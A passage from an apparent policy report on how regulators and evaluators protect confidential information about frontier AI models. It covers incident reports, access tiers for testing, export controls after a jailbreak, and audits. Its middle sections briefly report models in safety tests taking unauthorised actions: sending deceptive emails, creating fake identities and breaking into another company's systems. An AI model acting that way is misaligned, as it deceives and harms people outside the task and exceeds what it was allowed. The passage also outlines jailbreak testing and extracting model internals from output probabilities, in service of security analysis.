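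The deletion duty has no fixed deadline. An official could argue that the Commission still needs a file as long as it can still fine the developer. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) normally gives it five years to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years. Time spent in any court case about the decision doesn't count toward the limit. A security description could therefore stay in the Commission's files long after the investigation that produced it, unless officials review what they still need.

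Article 78 also leaves in force the EU's law on public access to documents, Regulation 1049/2001, which covers documents the Commission receives as well as those it writes. Our journalist, if an EU citizen or resident, could apply to the Commission for the incident report and should normally get an answer within 15 working days. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is "an overriding public interest in disclosure".

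The Commission must consult the developer unless it is already clear whether it should release the report. The developer can object, but the Commission decides. Either the journalist or the developer can challenge that decision in the EU courts. Those courts have let the Commission presume that releasing documents from competition investigations would do harm. The Commission would probably claim the same presumption for investigations under the AI Act.

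A developer cannot count on general claims of confidentiality to prevent the release of documents it gives a regulator. In 2020 the EU Court of Justice allowed the European Medicines Agency to release most of a clinical study report by PTC Therapeutics because the company had not explained specifically how disclosing each passage would harm it. A developer would do better to identify the passages that describe an unpatched flaw than to mark the whole document confidential.

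A developer's documents can also reach a competitor's representatives when the Commission is preparing to fine the competitor. Suppose the Commission is investigating Company A, and the Commission's file includes an incident report from Company B. Under the 2026 regulation, a limited number of A's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the file without redactions. They must keep it secret, even from A's own staff. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosure on those terms would harm B more than it would help A's defence.

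The regulation does not restrict these advisers' later careers, but until three years after the investigation ends, they must promptly tell the Commission if they take a job with A or another company in the same market. They must also confirm that they no longer have access to the documents and will continue to keep them secret. EU officials remain bound by the secrecy duty in Article 339 of the EU's founding treaty after they leave their posts.

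If the Commission thinks that information marked confidential can be disclosed, it must tell the company and allow a week for objections. If the company objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision, but it must wait at least one more week before releasing the information. That is enough time to ask a court for an urgent order, but perhaps not to replace a security system. If a company misses a deadline to justify its claims, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. Companies that volunteer documents for the proceedings also agree that the accused company may get access to them under these rules, so they too have reason to mark secrets carefully.

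Article 78 lets authorities exchange information and issue warnings across borders. They can also send confidential information to regulators outside the EU if an agreement with those regulators guarantees "an adequate level of confidentiality". The article does not require authorities to tell the developer first.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's law treats what developers publish differently from what they report to the state. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer can redact its published safety framework and transparency reports where "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As far as it safely can, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the unredacted text for five years. The state could therefore ask about the missing text later without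 having stored a copy itself.

Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law exempts them as a class from the California Public Records Act, along with developers' summaries of risks from internal use and reports by employees. The Legislature's stated reason is that releasing the information could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

The journalist would therefore probably get nothing in California, even after the developer had fixed the flaw. The office could refuse the whole report without considering how sensitive each paragraph was. SB 53 does not require the office to tell the developer about the request. But an exemption from the records act generally lets an agency withhold a document without forbidding its release, and it does not by itself prevent a judge from ordering disclosure in a lawsuit.

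The rule on who may read the files covers only some of them. The office must restrict reports "related to internal use of frontier models" to staff "with a specific need to know the information". This clearly covers the risk summaries and may cover reports of incidents during internal use. It does not cover reports of incidents involving models already on sale, although such a report could describe a flaw that anyone with an account could exploit.

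Sharing with other public bodies is easier. The office or the state's Attorney General may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but they may still share the reports despite those risks and without warning the developer.

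Once a federal agency has the report, the journalist can request it again under federal law. California's exemption does not bind federal agencies, and it would not count as a statute under the third federal exemption, which concerns acts of Congress. The agency would have to rely on another exemption, probably the less certain one for commercial information. By sharing a secret report, California could therefore cause part of it to become public.

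New York and Illinois modelled their laws on California's. If those laws do not exempt a document, the state's general records law applies. New York's records law protects information whose disclosure would cause "substantial injury to the competitive position" of a company or endanger the security of government computer systems. A company that asks for this protection when it submits a document gets a chance to defend its claim. Illinois's records law protects commercial information if the company said it was confidential when supplying it and disclosure would cause competitive harm.

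Treatment of a journalist's request for one incident report:

| Where the report is | Who decides | Main test | Does the developer get a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, under section 705(d) | The department; the President can authorise disclosure | Does the national defence require disclosure? | Not if the department refuses the request |
| Another US federal agency | The agency, then a court | Is the information commercial and confidential? | Yes, if the agency may have to release it |
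| European Commission | The Commission, then the EU courts | Would release harm security, business or an investigation, and does the public interest outweigh the last two? | Yes, unless the answer is already clear |
| California | Office of Emergency Services, then a court | Is it an incident report? | SB 53 does not require one |
| New York, under the general records law | The agency, then a court | Would release seriously injure the company's competitive position? | Yes, if the company asked for protection |
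| Illinois, under the general records law | The agency, then a court | Did the company claim confidentiality, and would release harm it competitively? | Depends on the agency's procedures |

### Forbidding, punishing and compensating

Confidentiality law is most effective when officials mean to obey it. It requires them to refuse journalists' requests and gives them a reason to refuse colleagues in other departments. It is less useful against mistakes. The criminal penalty in section 705(d) applies only to wilful violations, so an official who botches a redaction would not commit that crime.

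Federal employees risk prison for deliberate leaks, but SB 53 has no penalty for a state official who leaks an incident report. Its fines of up to $1 million apply to large developers that break the law. Article 78 also sets no penalty for officials, who instead face discipline under their employment rules or prosecution under national law.

Prosecutors can also struggle when officials leak the government's own plans. The defendants in *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022) had helped hedge funds trade on a health agency's confidential plans for payment rates. A federal appeals court held that the plans were not property under the fraud laws prosecutors had used. A leaked date for an AI licensing decision could raise the same problem, although a developer's trade secrets would still be its property.

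A company may be able to recover money if a government discloses its confidential information. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the government can owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets that a company submitted under a legal promise of confidentiality. In Europe, Stanley Adams reported his employer, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, to the European Commission for unfair competition, and the Commission passed on documents that helped the company identify him. In 1985 the EU Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay half of his losses.

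Compensation cannot make a document secret again, and courts in the United States will rarely stop a newspaper from publishing a leak. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded call about a matter of public concern, because he played no part in recording it. If criminals use leaked test results to attack a hospital, the hospital bears much of the loss, but trade-secret law compensates the developer.

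These laws do little to deter foreign intelligence services. In October 2018 US prosecutors charged the four Russian officers whom the Dutch had caught outside the chemical weapons inspectorate, but Russia does not extradite its citizens. Longer prison sentences for leaking would not stop a foreign spy either, but a confidentiality law can still reduce what there is to steal. Article 78 does so by limiting what authorities collect and requiring them to delete it.

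### The dispute over public and confidential reports

Broad exemptions can hide dangers from people who need to know. A flaw that let one developer's model escape may also be in software that other developers run. If California receives a report about the flaw, it may send the report to the public bodies listed in the law, but the list doesn't include competing developers or the software's maker. To warn them, officials would have to issue their own warning or ask a federal agency to issue one. Secrecy also makes it hard for voters and researchers to judge whether a company's safety claims are true, or whether officials acted on what they learned.

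*Secrecy Without Oversight* (Gauci, 2025) makes a related complaint about Europe, arguing that Article 78 lets companies delay regulators with poorly supported trade secrecy claims, while regulators must show that their requests are strictly necessary. The paper proposes requiring companies to prove specific harm from disclosure. They would have 30 days to justify a claim, after which the regulator would automatically see the material in a secure setting. The proposal rests partly on a February 2025 judgment in which the EU Court of Justice held that a credit-scoring company could not use trade secrecy as a blanket reason to refuse an explanation, and that an authority or court had to weigh the competing interests.

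His criticism is weaker for the largest AI models than for AI products in general. The Commission can fine the developers of these models for incorrect or misleading answers to its requests for information. The procedural rules of July 2026, adopted a year after Gauci wrote, also let the Commission set deadlines for justifying secrecy claims and disregard claims not justified in time. But those rules apply only once the Commission has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine.

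Gauci also notes that a good reason for refusing to publish a document may not be a reason for refusing to show it to a regulator bound by a duty of secrecy. A report could therefore have two parts. A public summary could state what happened, how serious it was, which products were affected and what users should do. A confidential annex would contain the attack steps, the developer's remaining weaknesses and the names of staff.

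Existing rules use parts of this approach. The Commission can require companies to supply a non-confidential version of a document, with a short description of everything they removed. California's office must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The office must leave out anything that would compromise public safety or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

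A yearly report is too slow to help other defenders. An incident that the office reviewed in January might not appear in it until the following January, and by then attackers could have found the flaw. Anonymity is also weak when only a few companies are large enough to be covered. If five developers report to the state and only one delayed a release that spring, readers could guess which one had the accident. The duty to publish covers only incidents, so the office doesn't have to release even a combined account of the risks from companies' internal use of their models.

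A summary written separately for each serious incident would work better than a yearly total or a redacted copy. The public file would never contain the secret text, so nobody could recover it by undoing a redaction. Officials could publish the summary once a fix was available, or earlier if attackers were already using the flaw, and send the technical details in confidence to the maker of the affected software. The developer would have an incentive to make the summary sound reassuring, so an official who had read the annex should check it before publication.

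## Licences, pre-release testing and access to the model itself

A licensing rule can expose the model itself as well as documents about it. Officials who only receive a report can read it and file it, but those who must approve a model before its release are accountable for that decision, and the developer's own test results are a weak basis for it. They will want someone independent to test the model, and the developer can hardly refuse because it needs their approval.

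The timing of a pre-release review adds to the risk. The model is finished but nobody can buy access to it yet, so a thief would get something that no customer or competitor has.

### Four ways to let an examiner in

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access by how much of the model an examiner can see. With black-box access, an examiner sends questions and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it gave each word, and may let the examiner train the model further on new data. With white-box access, the examiner can read and change the model's internal calculations.

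Where the model runs matters just as much for security, because an examiner can study a model's internals without receiving its weights. The table ranks four arrangements by the worst loss each could cause.

| Form of access | What the examiner can verify | What a compromised examiner account would yield | Can the developer end the exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries through the developer's interface | Whether the model gives dangerous answers with its safeguards on | Early use of an unreleased model; answers for training an imitation | Yes, by closing the account |
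| A variant with reduced safeguards | Roughly what the model can do when it does not refuse | Help with attacks or weapons until someone notices | Yes, except for answers already taken |
| Work on the developer's premises | How the model works inside; whether company records support its claims | Little from outside the building; design secrets if the examiner is dishonest | Yes, except for what the examiner remembers |
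| Weights copied to a government or contractor system | All of the above, using tests the developer never sees | The model itself, without its safeguards | No |

Ordinary queries show an examiner roughly what a customer would experience, but they are poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, because a refusal can hide it. Charnock and colleagues add that the results depend on how skilfully the examiner asks, and that such tests have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

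A login for this kind of test is fairly easy to steal but of little use to a thief. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) grades threats to remote testing by the skill they require, and rates phishing for an evaluator's login as something opportunistic professional hackers could do. An evaluator might also leave a password in an unprotected file or accidentally post an access key publicly. The thief could use the model a few weeks before everyone else, with its safeguards on, until the developer closed the account.

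A variant with reduced safeguards lets the examiner tell whether a model lacks a capability or is only refusing to use it. The developer might switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, or supply a version that was never trained to refuse them. Someone who stole the examiner's login could then use a version that customers can't buy. A dishonest examiner would already have that access. Charnock and colleagues give the example of an examiner who uses such a version to plan a cyberattack.

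Such a variant can do harm even if nobody misuses it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included sending deceptive emails and creating fake identities on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key safety classifiers. In a separate case, the contractor Irregular misconfigured a test of a Meta model, and the model then broke into another company's systems.

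#### Better evidence and bigger leaks

Grey-box access improves the evidence because an examiner can measure the chance of a rare answer without waiting for it to appear. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An examiner who asks 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). An examiner who can see the model's probabilities can calculate the chance of that exact answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

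The same numbers can reveal part of the model's design. At each step, a language model multiplies an internal list of numbers by a fixed table of weights to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the list has 8,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the 100,000 scores vary in only 8,000 independent ways. An examiner who collected the full scores for 10,000 different prompts could use standard linear algebra to find the length of the list, which is the rank of the matrix of scores, even if the developer had kept it secret.

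Charnock and colleagues cite research that recovered such details, and they warn that deeper access might let an examiner reconstruct some of the weights. In the example, the final table holds 800 million of the model's 400 billion weights, or 0.2 per cent. A competitor would learn something about the design but would not have a working copy.

#### Premises and copies

Testing on the developer's premises can give examiners deep access to the model with little risk from remote hackers. The examiners use the company's computers, and a phished password is useless if it works only in one room. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* prefers on-site tests for this reason, but considers them unfeasible across borders for now because states fear espionage by foreign examiners and no international body has authority over AI inspections.

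The main remaining danger is that an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally pass one company's methods to another by suggesting a technique that worked elsewhere.

On-site testing also has a drawback for governments, which may want to keep some test questions secret. If a government asked a model to exploit a classified weakness in a weapon, anyone who could read the developer's logs would learn of the weakness. If the government had its own copy of the weights, it could run the test without the developer seeing it.

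At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy a model with 400 billion weights, which takes up 800 gigabytes, in less than two hours. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could remove the safeguards and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The best-known leaks, of Meta's LLaMA and an older Mistral model, happened after the companies had given outsiders access. They are only two cases, but they suggest that developers should worry about leaks of authorised copies as well as break-ins.

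An intelligence agency would probably guard a copy better than a university or a customer, but such agencies lose secrets too. In April 2017 the Shadow Brokers, a hacking group, published tools that Microsoft said came from the National Security Agency (NSA). A month later, attackers used one of them in WannaCry, which locked computers in about 150 countries, including some in British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw that the tool exploited, but a developer could not disable a stolen model with a patch.

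An access arrangement that is less likely to fail can still have a higher average cost if its failure would do much more harm. Suppose an examiner's login has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen during a review and its theft would cause $10 million of harm, while a guarded copy of the weights has a 0.5 per cent chance of being stolen and its theft would cause $2 billion of harm. The copy is one-tenth as likely to be stolen, but its average cost is $10 million per review, compared with $500,000 for the login.

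The length of a review also affects the security risk. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most tests. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the specific model and repeat the ones that fail. But if an account had a 0.1 per cent chance of compromise each day, the total risk would rise from 0.7 per cent over a week to 3 per cent over 30 days.

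### What US agencies receive

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST.

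Developers often provide CAISI with models that have reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from across government may take part, which brings in specialists on weapons and hacking but also creates more accounts to protect. The agreements allow tests in classified settings, though NIST does not say whether developers supply the weights for these tests. A network cut off from the internet can't send queries to a developer's ordinary servers, so classified testing makes a local copy of the model more likely.

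Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the security agencies a larger role. The NSA's director uses a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners.

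The order makes this access subject to appropriate terms on four matters. Confidentiality terms would limit who officials can share information with, and cybersecurity terms would specify how they keep intruders out. Insider-risk terms could cover the screening and monitoring of the officials themselves. Intellectual-property terms would determine what the government may do with what it learns about the model's design.

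The order leaves the details of these terms to the agencies. It creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could seek a remedy for a leak only under a signed agreement or another law. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises developers to study the terms carefully before they take part. It also notes that a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets the secret threshold. The order lets developers ask, but they might have to reveal something about an unfinished model to get an answer.

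#### The unpublished framework

Officials completed the framework by their deadline in early August 2026. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House then went through the framework with a group of companies but did not publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

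Axios' *Scoop* was told that models under review would be stored in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Logs can help end a theft sooner, as the State Department's did in 2023, but they do not prevent it.

The most important question is whether the government receives the weights or the model stays on a guarded part of the developer's own system, and the word "stored" could mean either. Axios also reports that the framework would limit employees' access to the models during the review, which Nolan takes to mean the developer's employees. If she is right, fewer insiders could steal or misuse the model, but the rule could also keep away the people best able to fix problems the review finds.

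Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review. They reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. This limits exposure, because the government handles fewer versions and anyone using a leaked account would have the model for less time before the public gets it. But officials would also have less time to act on a warning before release.

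The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download after release, so keeping those weights secret would matter only until then. The exclusion is harder to justify on safety grounds, because a developer cannot recall an open model if someone later discovers a dangerous ability.

#### Trusted partners

The order also provides for the government and developers to choose "trusted partners" together. These organisations get early access to a covered model, partly to strengthen critical infrastructure against attacks. A hospital network or electricity company could use the model to find flaws in its software before criminals have an equally capable one.

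Each partner also gives attackers another way to reach the model. If 100 partners each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of an account compromise during the early-access period, the chance of at least one compromise would be 39 per cent (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰), however good the NSA's security was.

A list of partners would also help a thief choose whom to target. The US government already holds such information. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after a request from the government. OpenAI said it had told the government who was taking part.

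### Secrecy about the safeguards

Shortly after President Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The halt was to last while agencies implemented the order, and CAISI continued its internal evaluations.

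Some of this secrecy is reasonable on security grounds. A public ranking of models by hacking ability would help criminals choose a target. Publishing the benchmark might let a developer train its model to stay just below the threshold. Knowing where the government keeps models, or which contractor maintains the servers, would directly help an intruder.

Officials have not made this case in much detail. One told Axios that information does not have to be broadcast to everyone just because it is unclassified. Security may have been one motive among several, since the people who spoke to the *Journal* described a struggle over who would control model testing, and some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say.

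The critics Nolan quotes have different complaints. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, says rules meant to stop companies from endangering the public can't work if only those companies know them. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge so that people can question its decisions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute expects secret rules to be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's rules.

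Their best point about information security is that outsiders cannot tell whether the government protects the models well. A framework that forbids agencies to copy weights would look the same to them as one that lets agencies keep copies indefinitely. Companies that attended the briefings know more, but they need the government's goodwill and may not want to complain.

Most of the answers could be public. A thief would gain very little from knowing that reviewers must use the model on the developer's servers, delete their results after a year and report a breach within a day. Researchers and insurers could use those facts to judge the scheme. Addresses, staff names and test questions could stay secret.

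### The export-licence episode of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent it a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the restriction applied inside the United States as well as abroad. It also covered the company's own non-citizen staff, according to both the statement and Fortune (2026).

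Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

| Date in 2026 | What the government did | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Required a licence for any foreign national's access | Unavailable to customers worldwide | Unavailable to customers worldwide |
| 26 June | Exempted approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only | Returns to approved organisations | Still unavailable |
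| 30 June | Withdrew the controls on both models | Access begins to widen | Returns worldwide on 1 July |

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which quotes the letter of 26 June, reports that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, could change the list of approved organisations at any time, so the exemption was provisional. Mills puts the number of approved organisations at about 100. Lutnick announced the full withdrawal of the export restrictions four days after the letter, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic then restored Fable 5 worldwide.

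The dispute concerned a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Axios reports that Amazon had raised the concern and that the administration thought Anthropic did not respond seriously. Anthropic said the method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The flaws it found in a demonstration were minor and already known, and the company said other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in giving this account, but the government's letter gave no specific evidence that outsiders could use to check it.

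#### What the controls protected

The controls cut off access within hours, but they did not make the weights harder to steal. They addressed misuse of a model that customers could already reach, and nationality was a poor predictor of who would misuse it. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, and the letter stopped American criminals only because Anthropic had to shut out everyone.

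The ban on foreign staff may have made Fable 5 harder to fix. If any of the engineers who worked on its safeguards were foreign nationals, they could not use the model during the repairs. The exemption of 26 June let them use Mythos 5, but not Fable 5.

Withholding details of a jailbreak can also delay a fix. Anthropic said on the first day that it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, although it had seen a report that it believed was behind the decision. If officials avoid putting a working jailbreak in writing, there are fewer copies to steal. But the developer needs the exact method to block the jailbreak, so sending the details securely would have been safer than withholding them.

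A technical fix helped to end the episode. According to Free Press Journal, Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and found them extremely strong. If the classifier blocked exactly 99 per cent of attempts, someone who made 100 independent attempts would still have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), though the company would also have 100 chances to detect them.

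A review before release might have allowed this repair before customers depended on the model, but would not have guaranteed it. Anthropic says the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

#### What the controls disrupted

The shutdown lasted about 18 days and affected defenders as well as attackers. Anthropic said it was withdrawing a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Axios reports that allied countries lost capabilities they had used for cybersecurity. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

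The letter relied on a new legal theory. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter treated remote use of a model as an export, whereas the department's published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that using cloud software from abroad was not an export. Mayer Brown also calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. If applied strictly, such a rule could stop a foreign government's experts from testing an American model, even through the developer's interface.

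The Commerce Department involved fewer people than it would in an ordinary licence decision. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that the letter had not needed interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export-licence applications, so at least four departments could hold copies of a company's application. A private letter creates fewer copies but gives officials outside the Commerce Department less chance to question a mistake.

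Kessler also told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the order's voluntary route. Because of that threat, companies will probably submit more unreleased models for government review. If so, the June episode could increase the number of models that outsiders handle, even though the licence requirement lasted less than three weeks.

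The episode is a poor test of licensing in general, because the government acted after release, against one company and without published criteria. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. But the episode does show that a licence requirement can force a company to withdraw a product worldwide if it can't separate permitted users from forbidden ones. A future rule could reduce that risk by giving developers time to build a way to separate them, except in an emergency.

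### Auditors and evaluators as custodians

Governments can also require developers to hire private auditors. This keeps some secrets out of government files, but they can still leak through an audit firm's laptops, email accounts or disgruntled employees.

Auditors may see more than a regulator would. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting them examine models' internals, training processes and records of how companies use their computing power, and interview staff. It proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

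More confidence in an audit therefore usually requires more access. To limit exposure, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also want waiting periods before people move between audit firms and AI companies. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and with the security testers they hire. The comparison is fair, though the KPMG case shows that people in the audit business sometimes misuse confidential information.

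#### Illinois's audits

Illinois is the first US state to require audits of frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows the law's rules on safety frameworks. The threshold for a large developer is revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

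The auditor must get access to all the materials it needs but must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a Senate version of the bill from May, describes rules that could require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and could restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of papers.

These restrictions protect secrets but make the audit somewhat harder. An auditor without notes may find it hard to compare documents from different months, or to defend a critical finding if the company disputes it. A locked notebook that stays on the premises would solve much of this problem.

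Illinois also limits what the state learns from an audit. The developer keeps the full audit report and sends officials a copy with trade secrets and sensitive security details removed. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full text. A thief who stole the state's copy would therefore get little more than the developer had already put on its website. But officials might not be able to tell whether a redaction hides a server's address or a serious failure. The state also holds more sensitive files, because developers must send it incident reports and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments.

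Under the May amendment, the audit report would also name everyone who took part. A developer would have good reason to redact those names before publication.

#### Other texts and pledges

Most other proposals describe what examiners may see more fully than how they must protect it.

| Text or pledge | Who would examine the developer | Security duties or controls |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's audit law | Annual independent auditor | Follow the developer's security protocols and keep its information confidential |
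| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Annual auditor; licensed verification body | The developer can require auditors to read records on its premises |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies | Terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insiders and intellectual property, left to the agencies |
| California's AB 1405 | Auditors on a state register | A register and a way to report misconduct, which are not in themselves checks on security |
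| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Registration; a duty to warn officials of imminent dangers |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Outside evaluators working inside companies | Whatever the company and evaluator agree |

AB 1405, which the California Assembly passed in 2025, would have auditors enrol with a state agency. A register makes auditors harder to impersonate because developers can check their identity, but it also gives attackers a list of firms that may hold AI companies' secrets. The same applies to the evaluators that Anthropic's draft would register with the Commerce Department.

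A licence can do more than a register if the licensing authority inspects auditors' security before approving them. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme and a separate body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. An auditor that handled secrets carelessly would then risk losing its whole business rather than one client.

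Mills says that the American AI Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require developers to give the NSA "full access" to a model before release, so that the agency could test whether the model helps with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Full access might mean unlimited queries to an unrestricted version of the model, or a copy of its weights. The difference matters more to security than the length of the review. Congress could settle it by requiring the NSA to test on the developer's systems unless it can show why it needs a copy of the weights.

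Some developers have promised to give outside evaluators access without being legally required to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. Evaluators who work inside a company can see much more than visitors, and their notes can stay on its computers. But they would be long-term insiders, so a foreign intelligence service would have more time to recruit or deceive one of them.

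An examiner that serves several developers also concentrates their sensitive information outside government. Few firms have the skills to test frontier models, so one small firm could hold passwords, test results and security findings from most of the industry. Separate staff and computers for each client would limit the damage from a single break-in.

Developers also need to be told promptly when an examiner is breached, but the audit clause in the May version of Illinois's bill sets no deadline for telling them. Developers in Illinois can write a deadline into their security protocols before the first audits in 2028.

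## Asking for less information

Thieves can't steal information from a regulator that never collected it, so a regulator should collect only information that it could tolerate being leaked. To apply this rule, an official could note beside each question on a reporting form which decision the answer might change and what would happen if the answer became public the next day.

A regulator should drop any question whose answer would not affect a decision. This is data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping only the detail that a stated purpose needs. If the answer matters but a leak would do too much harm, officials need a safer way to learn it, and sometimes a less dangerous question is enough. For example, the names of the employees who can copy a model's weights would help a spy choose whom to recruit. Officials could instead ask how many employees have that access, since the number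 would be of little use to a spy but would still let officials distinguish a company that trusts ten people with the weights from one that trusts a thousand.

### Which developers and models to cover

If a law exempts a developer, none of its information enters government systems, but officials also learn nothing about the developer, even if it builds a dangerous model.

In their 2024 proposal for national registries, McKernon and colleagues would cover a model that meets any one of four conditions:

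- its training used at least 10²⁶ operations;
- its training data contained at least 10¹⁴ tokens;
- it has at least 10¹² active parameters, the weights it uses for each token;
- its training used at least 10²³ operations, and its data or abilities concern a high-risk field such as biological weapons or hacking.

They also wanted to limit repeat filings by letting a developer group versions of a model into a family and submit a full entry only for the most capable one. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the previous best by 20 per cent in size, computing power or training data, or by a similar margin on a test of dangerous abilities. For smaller changes, the developer would report only the new version's name.

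This rule has a gap. A company that increased its computing power by 15 per cent five times in a row would double it (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01) without ever exceeding the previous best by 20 per cent. It could do so for up to two years before it had to register a new family. Officials could close the gap by comparing each version with the last full entry.

McKernon and colleagues would require developers to register a model before its public release rather than before its training, so the registry would contain little about models still in development, the ones that interest thieves and traders most. But officials would not learn about a model that a company used only internally, or one that thieves stole during testing. McKernon and colleagues accept that models can do harm before release, and want governments to eventually know more about models in development.

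The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* objects to thresholds based on computing power. The Center, a think tank that promotes data-driven innovation, argues that a high-performing model can be dangerous even if its training used little computing power, and would have the rule cover models based on their performance instead.

Setting the threshold by a model's performance instead of the number of operations used to train it might identify risky models better, but it could also increase what the government collects. A count of operations reveals little about a model's abilities, whereas officials applying a performance threshold would need test results from every company near it, including those that turned out to be below it. Companies could assess themselves and keep the results, but officials would then have to trust them on whether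 the law applied.

The centre also asked for adjustments for open-source projects, which may have many informal contributors and no clear owner. At least one exemption is justified on security grounds, because officials have no use for a description of how a developer guards a model's weights once anyone can download them.

### How often companies report

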